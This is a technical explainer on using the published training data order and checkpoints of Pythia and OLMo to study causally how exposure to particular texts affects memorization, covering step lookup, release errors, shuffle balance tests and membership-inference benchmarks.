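# Using Known Training Data Order to Study How Exposure Shapes Language Models

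## What checkpoints and a known data order make it possible to study

Developers train a language model on text in a long series of small updates. For a few open models, they have published the exact order of that text, along with saved copies of the model from many points in training. Researchers can use both to ask narrow questions about cause and effect. For example, if a model trained on a news report at step 50,000, how does the model at step 100,000 differ from the one that would exist if the developers had left the report out? Researchers can't observe this difference directly because nobody trained the version without the report, but they can estimate it by comparing texts like the report with texts that happened to come later in the order.

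Pretraining is the first and longest phase of training, in which the model learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) in a text from the tokens before it. Developers join documents end to end and cut the result into blocks of fixed length, called packed sequences, so one block may hold several short documents or a slice of a long one. A batch is a group of packed sequences that the model processes together, and a step is one update of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, made on one batch. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved after a given step, and an epoch is one full pass through the training data. The log-likelihood of a text is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens; it is never above zero, and it rises toward zero as the predictions improve. Loss is the same quantity with the sign reversed, usually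 averaged per token, so a model that gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a loss of about 1.39 on it. Each step moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss on the current batch, and the learning rate sets how far they move. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) gives a simplified update rule, in which each step subtracts the learning rate times the gradient from the parameters, where the gradient is the direction in which the loss on that batch rises fastest. Real runs use a more elaborate rule and change the learning rate during training.

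### Pythia and OLMo

Much of the work on training order uses Pythia, a suite of models that the research group EleutherAI built for studying how models develop. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) describe eight model sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a curated collection of mostly English text, and once on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed. Every run lasts 143,000 steps, and each step uses 1,024 packed sequences of 2,048 tokens, for a total of about 300 billion tokens, or 146 million sequences. Each model has 154 checkpoints: one from before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps.

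Within each version of the corpus, all eight sizes trained on the same batches in the same order. If the news report is in batch 50,000 for the smallest model, it is in the same batch for the largest, so a difference in how well the two models predict it cannot come from when they trained on it. Biderman and colleagues also released a script that rebuilds the batches, so anyone can look up what a model trained on at a given step, though this takes some care over file formats and errors in the release.

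Researchers have a much finer record of the data than of the model. They can know the exact step at which the model trained on a text, but they can inspect the model only at the checkpoints before and after that step, which are about a million sequences apart. Lesci and colleagues therefore treat all the texts between two neighboring checkpoints as though the model had trained on them at the same moment.

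The answer to the opening question depends on which version of Pythia is used. The deduplicated corpus has 207 billion tokens, so models trained on it go through it about one and a half times. *CheckMIABench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that try to tell whether a text was in a model's training data, puts the end of the first pass at roughly step 98,500. By step 100,000, the model is therefore in its second pass and may have trained on the report again. The standard Pile, at 334 billion tokens, is longer than the training run, so models trained on it never start a second pass. But it contains duplicates, and another copy of the report may appear at any step. Lesci and colleagues used the deduplicated models for their main analysis and stopped at step 95,000.

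Pythia is old. Its largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, according to Ai2's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Olmicro*. Memorization researchers still use the suite. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) uses it because the checkpoints and data are available in detail and because earlier researchers have already searched the corpus exhaustively for duplicated and memorized sequences.

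OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is the other main family. In the technical report on its first release, Walsh, Bhagia and colleagues (2024) report that they joined the documents, cut them into chunks of 2,048 tokens and shuffled the chunks in the same way for every run, and that anyone can reconstruct each batch from the released files. Ai2's *Olmo 3*, the November 2025 announcement of the third generation, promises full traceability back to the training data. The checkpoints listed in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) show a first training stage of about 1.41 million steps, ten times the length of a Pythia run, followed by two shorter stages. Heineman (2026), in *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo*, describes the middle stage as about 1% of the training budget, spent on text the developers picked for quality.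 Because the developers chose to put that text late in training, the shuffle randomizes timing only within a stage.

The Olmicro models are the newest members of the family, and Ai2 presents them as Pythia's approach applied to a newer generation. They come in five sizes, from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with 1,707 checkpoints in total. Pretraining length varies with size, from 423 billion to 5.07 trillion tokens, so comparisons across sizes are less direct than in Pythia, where a given step is the same point in every run.

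Checkpoints are useful even to researchers who ignore the data order. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses about twenty checkpoints from each of several Pythia, OLMo and LLM360 models to chart when different skills emerge. Such a chart shows when a model changed but doesn't connect the change to any particular text. To make that connection, researchers need to know what the model trained on between checkpoints and have some idea of how it would have changed without that text.

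### The missing counterfactual

Statisticians use potential outcomes to describe what would have happened otherwise. Each unit in a study has one potential outcome for each treatment it might receive, and the effect of a treatment is the difference between two of these outcomes. For example, a patient has a potential blood pressure with a drug and another without it, but only one of them occurs.

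Lesci and colleagues carry this over to training. The unit is a packed sequence $x$, and the treatment is training on it at step $g$. The outcome $Y_c(x; g)$ is how well the model predicts $x$ at checkpoint $c$, which they measure by log-likelihood. They write $g = \infty$ for a sequence that the model never trains on. The question about the news report then asks for

$$Y_{100{,}000}(x;\, 50{,}000) - Y_{100{,}000}(x;\, \infty).$$

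They call this difference counterfactual memorization. Anyone with the checkpoint can compute the first term, but not the second, which is how well the model would predict the text if it hadn't trained on it. The first term alone is weak evidence of memorization, since a model may predict a standard software license well just because such licenses all read alike.

The direct remedy is to train the model again without the text, which is expensive at the scale of these models. Researchers have usually trained several models with the text and several without, and averaged over the runs. Lesci and colleagues object that the average describes how models of that design tend to treat the text, when the question was about one particular model.

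Using other texts to estimate the missing term takes less compute. A single substitute is not enough, since one text may just be easier than another. With a few thousand texts in each of the two groups being compared, the differences in difficulty largely cancel, provided the groups are alike to begin with. A researcher can then estimate an average, $\tau_{g,c}$, which is the mean of the difference $Y_c(x; g) - Y_c(x; \infty)$ over all the sequences that the model trained on at step $g$. This gives the average effect for the texts that the model trained on around step 50,000, rather than the effect for the one news report.

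At any checkpoint partway through the first pass, the known data order identifies texts the model has not yet seen, which can serve as a comparison group. *CheckMIABench* takes deduplicated Pythia at step 97,000 and compares sequences from before that point with sequences from the next 1,500 steps, stopping where the second pass begins. For the first 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, it uses the checkpoint at step 400,000 and draws the unseen texts from steps 401,000 to 452,000. Standard Pythia still has about 44 million sequences to come at step 100,000, but many of them will repeat text from earlier in the run (removing near-duplicates shrank the Pile by more than a third), so researchers must first remove those. Deduplicated Pythia has no unseen sequences left by then, so researchers must use an earlier checkpoint or texts that the developers held out of training altogether. Lesci and colleagues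 also account for how well the model predicted each group beforehand, a design known as difference-in-differences.

A comparison like this is a quasi-experiment, in the broad sense of a study that estimates the effect of a treatment the researcher did not assign, using groups that are comparable for some other reason. How far to trust the result depends on that reason. *Natural Experiments* (Titiunik, 2020) contrasts two cases from political science. In 1996, Copenhagen gave four of its fifteen districts their own local administrations, and officials picked the four to be representative of the city. In Texas, state senators drew lots to determine who would serve two-year terms and who would serve four-year terms. Both cases fit the broad definition, but some authors reserve the word quasi-experiment for cases like Copenhagen, where there was no lottery.

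A training shuffle uses a random number generator to place each sequence in the training order, regardless of its content. As long as the shuffle worked as documented, causal claims about the timing of exposure therefore have stronger support than those from most quasi-experiments in the social sciences.

### When a text is seen, and whether

In the Texas lottery, every senator was due to serve one two-year term and two four-year terms, and the slip decided only whether the short term came first or last. A shuffle likewise decides only when the model sees each text, provided the run completes its pass through the corpus. Partway through the pass, the model has seen some texts and not others. By the end it has seen them all, so a researcher who has only the finished model can compare early texts with late ones but cannot compare either with texts from the same shuffle that the model never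 saw.

The shuffle does not change what the corpus contains. People chose the texts in the Pile, and those texts differ from the ones left out in source, style and much else. For example, checkpoints can't show what Pythia would be like if the Pile had contained no computer code. Code is spread through the whole run, so no checkpoint after the very beginning comes from a model trained on plenty of text but no code. Answering such questions requires changing the data. *Rewriting History* (2025) defines the causal effect of a property of the data as the measurable change in a model's behavior after a controlled modification of that data. This definition covers far more than timing, but each answer requires a new stretch of training.

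Pythia also offers only one shuffle per corpus, so its results might be specific to that order. PolyPythia, a set of additional Pythia runs with different random seeds, provides some evidence on this. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares 160-million-parameter versions that differ only in data order, and finds that the broad pattern of which kinds of text contribute to learning at which stage stays the same, though one run deviates somewhat more than the others. This is reassuring about averages over whole domains of text, but less so about individual sequences.

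### Texts, facts and dispositions

How much researchers can learn from timing depends heavily on the outcome they study. The simplest outcome is memorization, where the model predicts or reproduces a particular sequence better because it trained on it. The treatment and the outcome concern the same text, and the data order shows when the model trained on that text.

A learned fact is less closely tied to any particular document. A model that can answer where a certain singer was born may have learned this from dozens of pages, each with its own wording and its own place in the order, and the question may not match the wording of any of them. A disposition, such as a tendency to assume that nurses are women, may form without any page stating the assumption, because any document that puts a pronoun near an occupation contributes a little.

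The method weakens as the text or pattern being studied becomes more common. Take a run that makes a single pass through the data in 143,000 steps. At step 50,000, it is 35% complete. Whether the model has seen a text that occurs only once depends on the shuffle. For a fact with 100 mentions in separate sequences, the model will typically have seen between 30 and 40 of them, which still leaves some variation. For a pattern with a million instances, the number seen will almost always be within half a percent of 350,000. Every such pattern will have had practically the same exposure by that point, regardless of the shuffle, so the researcher has no early and late groups to compare.

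Biderman and colleagues ran three case studies on Pythia, each measuring a different kind of outcome. In the study of memorization, they used the data order directly. They gave the 12-billion-parameter model the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and checked whether it produced the next 32 correctly. The sequences it completed were spread evenly over the training run, suggesting that a sequence's position made little difference to whether it was memorized. Lesci and colleagues later measured memorization by log-likelihood and found that position does matter. They suspect that the results disagree because the two studies used different measures and statistics.

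To study how models learn facts, Biderman and colleagues used trivia questions and counted how often the people and things in each question had appeared together in the text a given checkpoint had seen. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy began to correlate with these counts after about step 65,000. Shuffling the data only partly helps show whether the mentions caused the higher accuracy, because it randomizes when they appear but not how many there are. A singer with thousands of mentions also differs from an obscure one in other ways that could make the question easier.

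To study gender bias, they changed the training data instead of relying on timing. They went back to a checkpoint 7% before the end of the run, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining text, and retrained the model from there.

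## Finding the training step at which a document was seen

To analyze training order, a researcher first finds the step at which the model trained on a given text, then picks the checkpoints on either side of that step. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the effort goes into finding every copy of the text and making sure that the data files and checkpoints belong to the same run.

### Looking up a text in Pythia

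EleutherAI publishes the Pile in tokenized, shuffled form, with separate files for the standard and deduplicated versions. Its README (Ecosyste.ms copy, March 2025) explains how to read them. The researcher downloads the 21 pieces of the chosen version, joins them with the script `unshard_memmap.py` and puts the index file in the same folder. A second script, `batch_viewer.py`, takes a first and last training step and saves the sequences from that range as rows of token IDs. Each row has 2,049 tokens instead of 2,048 because the extra token is the target of the model's last prediction. EleutherAI advises against retokenizing the Pile, since the resulting order might differ.

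The rows are in training order, so the position of a match gives its step. To search them, the researcher converts the text into token numbers with Pythia's tokenizer. A run of a few dozen tokens from the middle of the text works better than one from the start, because the tokenizer may encode the first word differently depending on whether a space or a line break comes before it.

Suppose the match is in sequence 60,000,000, counting from zero. Each step uses 1,024 sequences, so sequence $i$ belongs to step

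$$s = \left\lfloor \frac{i}{1{,}024} \right\rfloor + 1,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Here 60,000,000 / 1,024 = 58,593.75, which gives step 58,594. (`batch_viewer.py` numbers steps from zero, so in that script it is 58,593.) The checkpoint at step 58,000 comes from before the model trained on the sequence, and the one at step 59,000 is the first regular checkpoint from after it.

By step 59,000 the model has had 406 further updates on other text, so some forgetting may already have happened. The delay ranges from zero to 999 updates, depending on where the text falls between checkpoints. Checkpoints are closer together early in the run. For example, a text from step 300 falls between the checkpoints at steps 256 and 512.

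Gaps between checkpoints are hard to fill in after training. *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*, released in 2026, has a checkpoint every 50 steps through part of early training, because an interval of 1,000 steps was too coarse for the behavior under study. But it is a new run with its own seed, so EleutherAI's order files don't apply to it. Retraining from a published checkpoint doesn't recover the original path exactly either. In *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, a researcher retrained the 70-million-parameter model from its published initial weights on the same corpus. After 1,000 steps, the cosine similarity between the new and published parameters was 0.93, where 1 would mean they point in the same direction. The same researcher's tests on the 2.8-billion-parameter model suggest that much of the drift comes from rounding, which varies with how the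 hardware groups additions.

### Split documents and repeated texts

A document is often seen at more than one training step. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) explains that the software that trained Pythia shuffles the documents and then packs them into sequences. A 500-token news report has about a one in four chance of being split between two sequences, and a 10,000-token report is split across five or, more often, six. The software can then shuffle the sequences, which scatters the pieces of a long document across the run. The researcher should therefore look up each piece separately and keep a list of steps for the document.

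Shuffling before packing also means that a new random seed produces new sequences, with different cuts and different neighbors. A sequence number from the original Pythia run therefore doesn't locate the same text in one of the additional PolyPythia runs, and the researcher has to search again. EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1* model card says that index files are available for this, one set for each seed from 0 to 9. The card also lists three 160-million-parameter runs that vary only the data order and three that vary only the initial weights.

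The search has to find any earlier copies of the document too, because they would spoil the comparison. If the report in sequence 60,000,000 also appeared at step 20,000, the model at the step 58,000 checkpoint would already have trained on it. Using the deduplicated corpus only partly solves this. Biderman and colleagues removed near-duplicates by comparing whole documents at a similarity threshold of 0.87, so a short report quoted in full on a much longer page would fall well below the threshold, and both copies would stay in. Searching for several short runs of tokens from different parts of the text is safer, since a copy with a few changed words will still match some of them.

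### Where the second pass begins

Sources disagree about when the deduplicated runs start their second pass, which repeats a little under half of the corpus. Biderman and colleagues put the boundary at 207 billion tokens. At 2,097,152 tokens per step, that is about step 98,700, or between 98,500 and 98,900 if the token count is rounded. *CheckMIABench* gives step 98,500, which is consistent with that range. Lesci and colleagues, however, treat step 95,000 as the end of the first pass and steps from 96,000 on as the second.

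The gap might come from a line in Pythia's published configuration that divides the data into training, validation and test portions in the ratio 969 to 30 to 1. If EleutherAI held back the 3.1% assigned to validation and test, the first pass would end near step 95,600. But EleutherAI's instructions for reproducing the run use the same files for all three portions, so the ratio may have had no effect.

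The best estimate of where texts begin to repeat is step 98,700, and 95,000 is a safe place to stop. Researchers who need the steps in between can locate the boundary by sampling texts from each batch after step 95,000 and searching for them earlier in the training order. The share found should jump from almost none to almost all at the boundary.

### Rebuilding the order in OLMo

For the OLMo models, the researcher works out the order from the token files and the shuffle settings. MaxText, a training library from Google, reimplements this process for the third generation. Its *OLMo numpy pipeline (dataset_type=olmo_grain)* covers the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, with sequences of 8,192 tokens. The program cuts each token file into sequences of that length, drops any leftover tokens at the end of the file, and numbers the sequences from the first file to the last. It then shuffles all the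 numbers into an order that depends only on the seed and the epoch.

To look up a text, the researcher follows the same steps. If the text starts at token 1,000,000 of a file, dividing by 8,192 and rounding down puts it in sequence 122 of that file. If the earlier files contain 5,000,000 sequences, its overall number is 5,000,122. The researcher finds that number's position in the shuffled list, then divides the position by the number of sequences per step, as with Pythia. A text in the leftover tokens at the end of a file has no step, because the model never trained on it in that pass.

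This approach can go wrong without any error message. According to MaxText's documentation, changing the sequence length, the tokenizer or the list of files changes the order of the whole corpus. The library computes a fingerprint from these settings so that users can detect a mismatch, and researchers who rebuild the order themselves should do the same. Ai2's training library, OLMo-core, has a function that records where each document starts and ends in a token file (OLMo-core's *data.utils*), which makes it easier to find the whole document that contains a matching phrase.

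OLMo-core's *Datasets and Data loading* also describes an alternative to packing called dataset decomposition, in which each sequence comes from a single document and all the sequences in a batch have the same length. Users can make some lengths more common at certain points in an epoch. The step at which a document is seen would then depend partly on its length, so it helps to check the configuration before assuming an ordinary shuffle.

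A step number must also be paired with the training stage it belongs to. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the recorded training data order of Pythia and several OLMo releases, including OLMo 2. They note that their method also works within a single shuffled stage of a longer run.

| Suite | Model sizes | Order information | Checkpoints and stages |
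|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M to 12B | Shuffled token files, one order per corpus | 154 per model, every 1,000 steps from step 1,000; one stage |
| PolyPythia | 14M to 410M | Index files for each seed | 154 per run, on Pythia's schedule; one stage |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | Token files and a fixed shuffle of 2,048-token sequences | Every 1,000 steps |
| OLMo 2 | 1B to 32B | Recorded order within each stage | Pretraining, then a shorter second stage |
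| Olmo 3 | 7B and 32B | Token files, seed and epoch; 8,192-token sequences for the 7B model | Three stages, the first about 1.41 million steps long |

The Olmicro models have about 340 checkpoints per size, more than twice as many as Pythia.

Pythia remains the easiest place to start, especially for comparisons across model sizes, because models of every size saw the training data in the same order. PolyPythia is suited to testing whether a result depends on that order, though only up to 410 million parameters. Two of its runs at that size, seeds 3 and 4, had sudden spikes in loss, and van der Wal and colleagues treat them as outliers. Olmo 3 is better for studying longer, more recent training, but finding the step at which a document was seen takes more work.

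### Errors in the Pythia releases

A correct lookup is of little use if the checkpoint isn't what its name suggests, which has been true of several Pythia checkpoints. The oldest problem is in the first version of the suite, now labeled v0. EleutherAI trained that version's 160M, 410M and 1.4B models for 71,500 steps on batches twice as large as those for the other sizes, then doubled the step labels to match. The checkpoint labeled step 1,000 is therefore from step 500. The labels still track the amount of text, so sequence 60,000,000 would first be included at label 59,000 as before, but anyone who counts updates from the labels will get twice the true number. The current repositories have no "v0" in their names, but a name without "v0" doesn't identify the version used in older studies, because EleutherAI replaced the original models under the same names on March 31, 2023. For work from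 before that date, the batch size needs to be checked instead.

EleutherAI also renamed every model in January 2023, when it began to count all parameters. The 1.4B model was previously called 1.3B, and the 70M model was called 19M. Counting the parameters in a downloaded file shows which model it contains.

EleutherAI's 2025 README wrongly listed the two smallest models, 14M and 31M, as trained on the standard Pile. A personal web page, *Pythia: what the released paths let us see*, reports that both had trained on the deduplicated Pile, and that EleutherAI renamed them in late February 2026 and put standard-Pile models under the old names. EleutherAI's own pages support the main point. The model card for *Pythia-14M-deduped* lists the deduplicated Pile as the training data, and the *PolyPythias* collection now includes that model alongside the nine other seeds. Only the personal page gives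 the date of the change, and the model card still states that no standard version of the 14M model exists.

This matters for the PolyPythia results because the nine additional seeds all used the standard Pile. According to the same web page, the published comparisons at 14M and 31M used the old files for the original seed, so they changed the corpus as well as the seed. Researchers can avoid this by recording the exact commit (the identifier of a repository version) for every model they download, since the weights under a given name can change.

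The same page, citing a discussion in EleutherAI's repository, reports that the 6.9B and 12B models started from a different kind of random initialization because their configuration files left out a setting. The configuration table in the Pythia paper gives a single initialization method for all sizes, so a researcher should check the individual configuration files and measure the spread of the weights in each step-0 checkpoint. A difference in initialization would not affect a lookup or a comparison within one model, but it would weaken any claim that two models differ only in size.

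The 2.8B models have had the most serious faults. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* reports that some weight files in the standard model's repository were identical at every step, while others were copies of the deduplicated model. The deduplicated model itself appears to have trained on the standard Pile. EleutherAI was fixing the corrupt files at the time of publication. A quick test is to compute the loss on the same few hundred texts at several widely spaced checkpoints. If the loss doesn't change at all, the files are copies.

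Another test checks the order, the corpus and the labels together. Lesci and colleagues expect any normally trained model to predict a text at least slightly better just after training on it. A researcher can therefore take a few hundred sequences that should fall between steps 58,000 and 59,000, and a few hundred from much later in the first pass. The log-likelihood of the first group should rise more between the checkpoints at those two steps. If it doesn't, even with a larger sample, something in the lookup is probably wrong.

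Comparing parameters is a much weaker test. The researcher on the 2.8B project retrained the 70M model for 128 steps on the preshuffled files, once in file order and once after shuffling the sequences again. The two runs trained on different batches, but their parameters were almost equally close to those of the published checkpoint, with cosine similarities of 0.999866 and 0.999869.

### Storage and computing time

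At two bytes per token, the text for a full Pythia run takes about 600 GB of disk space, and joining the downloaded pieces temporarily needs space for a second copy. EleutherAI warns that merging the separate set of files it provides for retraining takes over a day, though it needs no more than 5 GB of memory. Searching all 600 GB takes 20 minutes on a disk that reads 500 MB per second, so a handful of lookups doesn't justify building an index. Researchers who need only one stretch of training can export 1,000 steps at a time, or about 4 GB.

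A single checkpoint of EleutherAI's *pythia-1.4b-deduped* takes up 2.93 GB, so all 154 would take up about 450 GB. The full set takes up only about 8 GB for the 14M model but about 3.6 TB for the 12B model. Few studies have to store all the checkpoints at once, since a script can download one, score the texts with it and delete it before fetching the next.

The computation required depends on how many texts the researcher scores and at how many checkpoints. Lesci and colleagues used 16,300 sequences at 96 checkpoints, or about 1.6 million evaluations and 3.2 billion tokens per model. That is roughly 1% of the tokens in a Pythia training run, and scoring a token takes about a third as much computation as training on it. Biderman and colleagues used 72,300 A100 GPU-hours to train the 12B model. At the same efficiency, scoring all the sequences at all 96 checkpoints of that model would take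 around 260 GPU-hours.

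## Checking that the shuffled order amounts to random assignment

Exposure times support causal claims only if they are unrelated to the texts' characteristics. Shuffling should ensure this, but developers don't shuffle everything, and texts can share content however well they are shuffled.

### The exchangeability assumption

Kuditipudi and colleagues give a precise definition. Let $x_i$ be a text and $t_i$ the step at which the model trained on it. The run is shuffled if, for any permutation $\sigma$ (any fixed way of swapping the steps around), the two collections

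$$\{(x_i, t_i)\}_{i=1}^{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \{(x_i, \sigma(t_i))\}_{i=1}^{n}$$

have the same probability distribution. In other words, before the run began, every way of assigning the available steps to the texts was equally likely. Statisticians call this property exchangeability. If four texts fill two steps with two texts each, there are six possible arrangements, each with a probability of one in six. The definition places no conditions on the texts themselves, which can be as unrepresentative as the developers like. It also holds within a random sample of the run, so a researcher can work with a few thousand sequences instead of 146 million.

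Economists make the same assumption about staggered rollouts, in which people or places start a treatment at different dates. Roth and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs*, apply it to a training program that reached Chicago police officers in a randomized order. With $N$ units, of which $N_g$ start at date $g$, they give every possible assignment the same probability:

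$$\frac{\prod_g N_g!}{N!}.$$

For the four texts, this is $2! \times 2! / 4!$, or one in six. In Pythia, $N_g$ is 1,024 at every step.

Athey and Imbens (2018), in *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption*, also treat each unit's potential outcomes as fixed, so all the uncertainty in an estimate comes from the assignment of dates. This suits a training run, where the researcher often has the entire corpus and there is no larger population to generalize to. They note that randomizing the dates doesn't guarantee that a treatment has no effect before it starts, an assumption known as no anticipation. People may hear about a policy and adjust to it early, but a text can't affect a model before the model trains on it. If an effect seems to come before the exposure, either the record is wrong or the content reached the model by another route.

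Difference-in-differences can work with a weaker assumption called parallel trends, which is that without the exposure, the average outcomes of the two groups would have changed by the same amount. Lesci and colleagues rely on it because their comparison group comes from the Pile's validation set, which EleutherAI never deduplicated, so its texts may be easier or harder to predict than the training texts. The estimate is still sound as long as the model would have improved on both at the same pace without the exposure.

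The weaker assumption, that the trends are parallel, can hold on one scale and fail on another. Suppose that, without any exposure, the typical probability of a correct token rises from 0.2 to 0.3 in one group and from 0.4 to 0.6 in the other. The trends are parallel in log-probability, which rises by 0.41 in both groups, but not in probability, which rises by 0.1 in the first and 0.2 in the second. Random timing avoids this problem because it gives the two groups the same expected distribution of outcomes.

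It is therefore better to take both groups from the same shuffle where possible. Roth and Sant'Anna make a similar point using Deshpande and Li's study of US social security office closures. Deshpande and Li could predict which offices would close but not when, so comparing offices that closed early with those that closed later was safer than comparing them with offices that stayed open.

### What the developers shuffled

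In Pythia, shuffling assigns a random training step to each packed sequence, so documents in the same sequence always share an exposure time. Lesci and colleagues note that no marker separates these documents and that the model can use earlier ones to predict later ones. Roth and Sant'Anna discuss the equivalent case of a program that enrolls whole families at once, and recommend analyzing families instead of individuals. By the same reasoning, 3,000 short documents from 1,000 sequences count as 1,000 units when a researcher calculates standard errors.

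Analyzing whole documents can also introduce a bias if a researcher dates each one by its first exposure. A document that fits in one sequence appears, on average, halfway through the pass. If a longer document spans six sequences and the software scatters them at random, the first appears about one seventh of the way through (for $k$ pieces, the average is $1/(k+1)$). Long documents will therefore be overrepresented in the early group even if the shuffle worked perfectly, as will texts with several copies. Researchers can avoid this bias by analyzing individual sequences or by comparing only documents with the same number of pieces.

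Some pipelines might shuffle only the order of files. If each file comes from one source, a corpus of 500 files then has only 500 random units, even if it contains millions of sequences. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark for how well language models predict text, points out that two models with the same document order can still have different training orders, because a different tokenizer or sequence length changes how documents are packed into sequences.

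A shuffle covers only one stage of a run, and developers often change the mix of text between stages, especially for the cooldown. A late text may therefore be easier to predict because of its source. Roth and Sant'Anna suggest estimating the effect separately in each group of units that shared a randomization, then pooling the results. Separate estimates can matter even when the corpus stays the same. The first 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained for 556,000 steps, or about 1.25 passes through its corpus, and according to *CheckMIABench* the last quarter-pass used a new shuffle. The two parts need separate analyses, and the model had already seen every text in the second part.

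### When developers sort the text

A curriculum is a deliberate ordering of the training text, usually from easy to hard. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained models with Pythia's architecture, from 14 million to 1 billion parameters, on a fixed set of packed sequences from the Pile. Some runs used a random order. In others, they sorted the sequences by how common the words were, by the age at which people typically learn them, or by the variety of verbs. These scores were easily computed stand-ins for difficulty. In a sample of 100,000 sequences, their average correlations with the models' loss were 0.73, 0.62 and 0.76.

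Sorting by difficulty also sorted the text by source. In the word-frequency order, which starts with the rarest words, code from GitHub and posts from StackExchange were more common early on, medical abstracts near the middle, and general web pages late. Under the random order, the mix of sources stayed close to the corpus average throughout.

Comparing early and late texts in such a run would largely mean comparing code with web pages. Code has a lower loss on average, so the early texts would look better remembered regardless of what the model had retained. Difference-in-differences probably wouldn't fix this. As code becomes rarer in the batches, the model may get worse at predicting code in general while it improves on web pages, which would violate parallel trends.

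Elgaar and Amiri suggest sorting within each source, or matching the mix of sources across the run, to separate the effect of difficulty from that of source. This would help with their question about curricula, but it wouldn't make the timing random, because difficulty would still determine where each text falls within its source. Even in a fully sorted run, researchers can compare texts just before and just after a checkpoint, which have almost the same difficulty score, although the model has trained only on the earlier ones. This comparison estimates the immediate effect of exposure, but not how quickly it fades.

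### Tests of balance

If the shuffle worked, early and late texts should be alike in every respect that training can't have changed. Athey and Imbens prove that we can't tell from dates and outcomes alone whether timing was random, so a test needs further information. Training runs provide plenty, including each text's source, length and wording. For example, if 8% of sequences contain code, random samples of 10,000 early and 10,000 late sequences should both contain about 8%. In 19 out of 20 cases, the two shares will be within 0.75 percentage points of each other.

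Difficulty is the most important characteristic to check, and researchers can measure it using a model trained in a different order. Kuditipudi and colleagues scored texts from the deduplicated 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia run with two models. Log-likelihood was clearly correlated with training order under the model from that run, but the correlation was close to zero under the standard Pythia model of the same size, which was trained in a different order. If late texts had simply been easier, the correlation would have appeared under both models. Researchers can also use the extra PolyPythia runs from van der Wal and colleagues for this check.

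A researcher can also compare the groups' losses at a checkpoint saved before the model trained on either group. This test can detect more kinds of difference than comparing source or length, but a difference in loss is harder to interpret. The shuffle may be faulty, the step numbers may be wrong, or one group may contain more text that the model has already seen elsewhere. A difference in source or length points more directly to the shuffle or the step lookup.

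Roth and Sant'Anna warn that tests like these can miss real violations, and that using them to decide whether to go ahead with an analysis can distort its results. They consider knowing how the assignment happened to be better evidence. For a training run, that knowledge comes from the shuffling code, its seed and the configuration file.

### CheckMIABench

The most thorough published check of balance in these models comes from research on membership inference, which tries to tell whether a text was in a model's training data. Earlier benchmarks often compared training and non-training texts that were easy to tell apart for other reasons. WikiMIA, for example, compares Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with articles from after the start of 2023. *CheckMIABench* cites work by Das and colleagues, who built a classifier that used only word counts, without consulting the language model. The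 classifier identified 94.7% of the older articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the newer ones, and it outperformed every membership test on that benchmark.

*CheckMIABench* avoids this by taking its seen texts from before a checkpoint and its unseen texts from after it, in the same shuffle. To check the split, the paper trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart from the text alone. For each of four ways of turning text into numbers, it tried three kinds of classifier and reported the best result. Each classifier was trained on 4,000 texts for Pythia or 8,000 for OLMo, and tested on 1,000 new texts from each group.

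They measured success by AUC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen seen text a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. They then ran six membership tests that do use the model on five Pythia sizes, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and five of the six on OLMo 7B.

| Method | Consults the model under study | AUC, Pythia | AUC, OLMo 7B |
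|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | No | 0.505 | 0.491 |
| Weighted word counts (TF-IDF) | No | 0.503 | 0.491 |
| Word2Vec embeddings | No | 0.490 | 0.494 |
| BERT embeddings | No | 0.497 | 0.496 |
| Loss | Yes | 0.506 to 0.513 | 0.505 |
| Min-K (loss on the least likely tokens) | Yes | 0.489 to 0.502 | 0.504 |
| Min-K++ (a normalized version of Min-K) | Yes | 0.489 to 0.499 | 0.490 |
| Zlib (loss relative to compressed length) | Yes | 0.499 to 0.500 | 0.499 |
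| MoPe (change in loss after adding noise to the parameters) | Yes | 0.487 to 0.504 | not tested |
| ReCaLL (change in loss after adding a prefix) | Yes | 0.487 to 0.498 | 0.521 |

The standard errors are all about 0.013, so none of these scores differs significantly from 0.5. The first four rows support the claim that the seen and unseen groups are balanced, but they can't prove it, because a classifier trained on a few thousand texts may miss subtle differences. The margin of error also allows a true AUC of about 0.52, even for the patterns the classifier did learn.

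### What the membership results imply about exposure

Training on a text may still leave a trace despite the results in the other six rows. A membership test has to classify individual texts, and the differences in difficulty between texts are probably far larger than the effect of a single exposure. A researcher estimating an average effect can cancel out much of that variation.

Suppose that exposure lowers loss by 5% of a standard deviation, where the standard deviation describes how much loss varies from text to text. If the losses are normally distributed, the loss test would have an AUC of

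$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.05}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.514,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 1,000 texts in each group, that is about one standard error above chance, and the study would probably miss it. With 100,000 texts in each group, the difference between the average losses would be about 11 standard errors. Subtracting each text's loss before exposure would also help, because it removes most of the differences in difficulty. The loss test's actual scores of 0.506 to 0.513 on Pythia are compatible with an effect of this size and with no effect at all.

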